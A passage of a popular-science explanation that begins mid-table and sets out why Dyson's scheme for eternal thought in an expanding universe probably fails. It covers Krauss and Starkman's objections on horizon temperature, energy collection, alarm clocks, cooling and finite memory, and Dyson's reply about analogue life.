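| 10^15 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 4,995 | 99.9% |

Each time the creature's age increases 100,000-fold, its total thought grows about tenfold and it uses nine-tenths of its remaining energy, so it never runs out of energy or stops thinking.

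### Why the plan probably fails

Dyson's creature has to keep getting colder, and constant dark energy prevents this. An accelerating universe has an event horizon, which fills space with faint radiation at about 10^(−30) kelvin. Anything colder than that warms up again unless a refrigerator protects it, and the refrigerator uses more energy than the creature saves by staying colder. The radiation can't serve as fuel either, because cooling a body takes more energy than anyone could gain from letting it warm up.

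Once the temperature can't fall any further, every thought takes a fixed amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. That number could still be enormous. On Dyson's estimate of the complexity of human awareness, a moment equivalent to about a second of human experience would take about 10^(−30) joules at the lowest temperature. If somebody could turn the Sun's entire mass into usable energy, it would be enough for roughly 10^77 such moments.

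Krauss and Starkman also argue that the scheme fails in any universe that expands for ever:

- No civilisation can collect an infinite amount of energy. Matter thins out as space expands, and a machine's gravity can draw in material only from a limited region. Machines that gather radiation also end up with a finite total.
- A sleeper needs an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and however well somebody builds it from a finite amount of matter, it will eventually break. With a failure rate of one in a million per sleep, the chance of surviving a million sleeps is only 37 per cent. Nobody is awake to repair the clock.
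- Cooling stops working. The wavelength of the heat that a body gives off grows as the body gets colder, and eventually becomes much longer than the body itself. At that stage the body can hardly radiate at all.
- A finite number of particles can hold only a finite memory. A computer that erases nothing can in principle run on almost no energy, but it can only rearrange the data it already has. To observe anything new, it must sooner or later erase something, and that takes energy.

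The last objection seems the hardest to answer, because it applies however well a civilisation saves energy. It is also why Tipler requires memory to grow without limit. Krauss and Starkman don't count a mind that repeats the same thoughts for ever as life. Someone could still accept such a mind, but it would be an odd end point for the growth of intelligence.

Dyson later replied that their argument holds for digital life, which stores information in separate states. He thought that analogue life, based on continuously varying quantities, might still last for ever if the expansion didn't accelerate. Nobody knows whether a mind could work like that at temperatures close to absolute zero. A creature whose body grew with the universe might be able to go on radiating and storing new memories, but constant dark energy would prevent this too, because it limits the size of any structure whose parts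 must stay in contact. Ord calculates that anything more than about 17.3 billion light-years from an isolated group can never return to it.

Krauss and Starkman say life might be able to create new universes, or use strong gravity to move information in or out of distant regions, but they consider this far more speculative than the rest of their paper. Ord mentions that if someone could extract energy from dark energy, the supply would grow without limit as space expanded. But Krauss and Starkman say that extracting it is impossible while the density of dark energy stays constant.

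Their case is strongest for an accelerating universe, where the lowest temperature alone is enough to make Dyson's scheme fail. For other expanding universes, it depends more on assumptions about consciousness, especially that thinking is a form of computation. But a different future for dark energy might not be better for life. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) lists more than a dozen proposed fates of the universe, from a big crunch to a big rip, and describes most of them as dead ends for life.

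On the standard model, then, a saturated cosmos would last a very long time but not forever. Krauss and Starkman estimate that energy could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10^50 years, unless matter decays first. Long before then, the stars would have gone out, and many of their remnants would have drifted away from the merged galaxy into empty space. Available energy sets the ceiling K in the logistic equation, and here K eventually falls to zero however intelligent the population has become.
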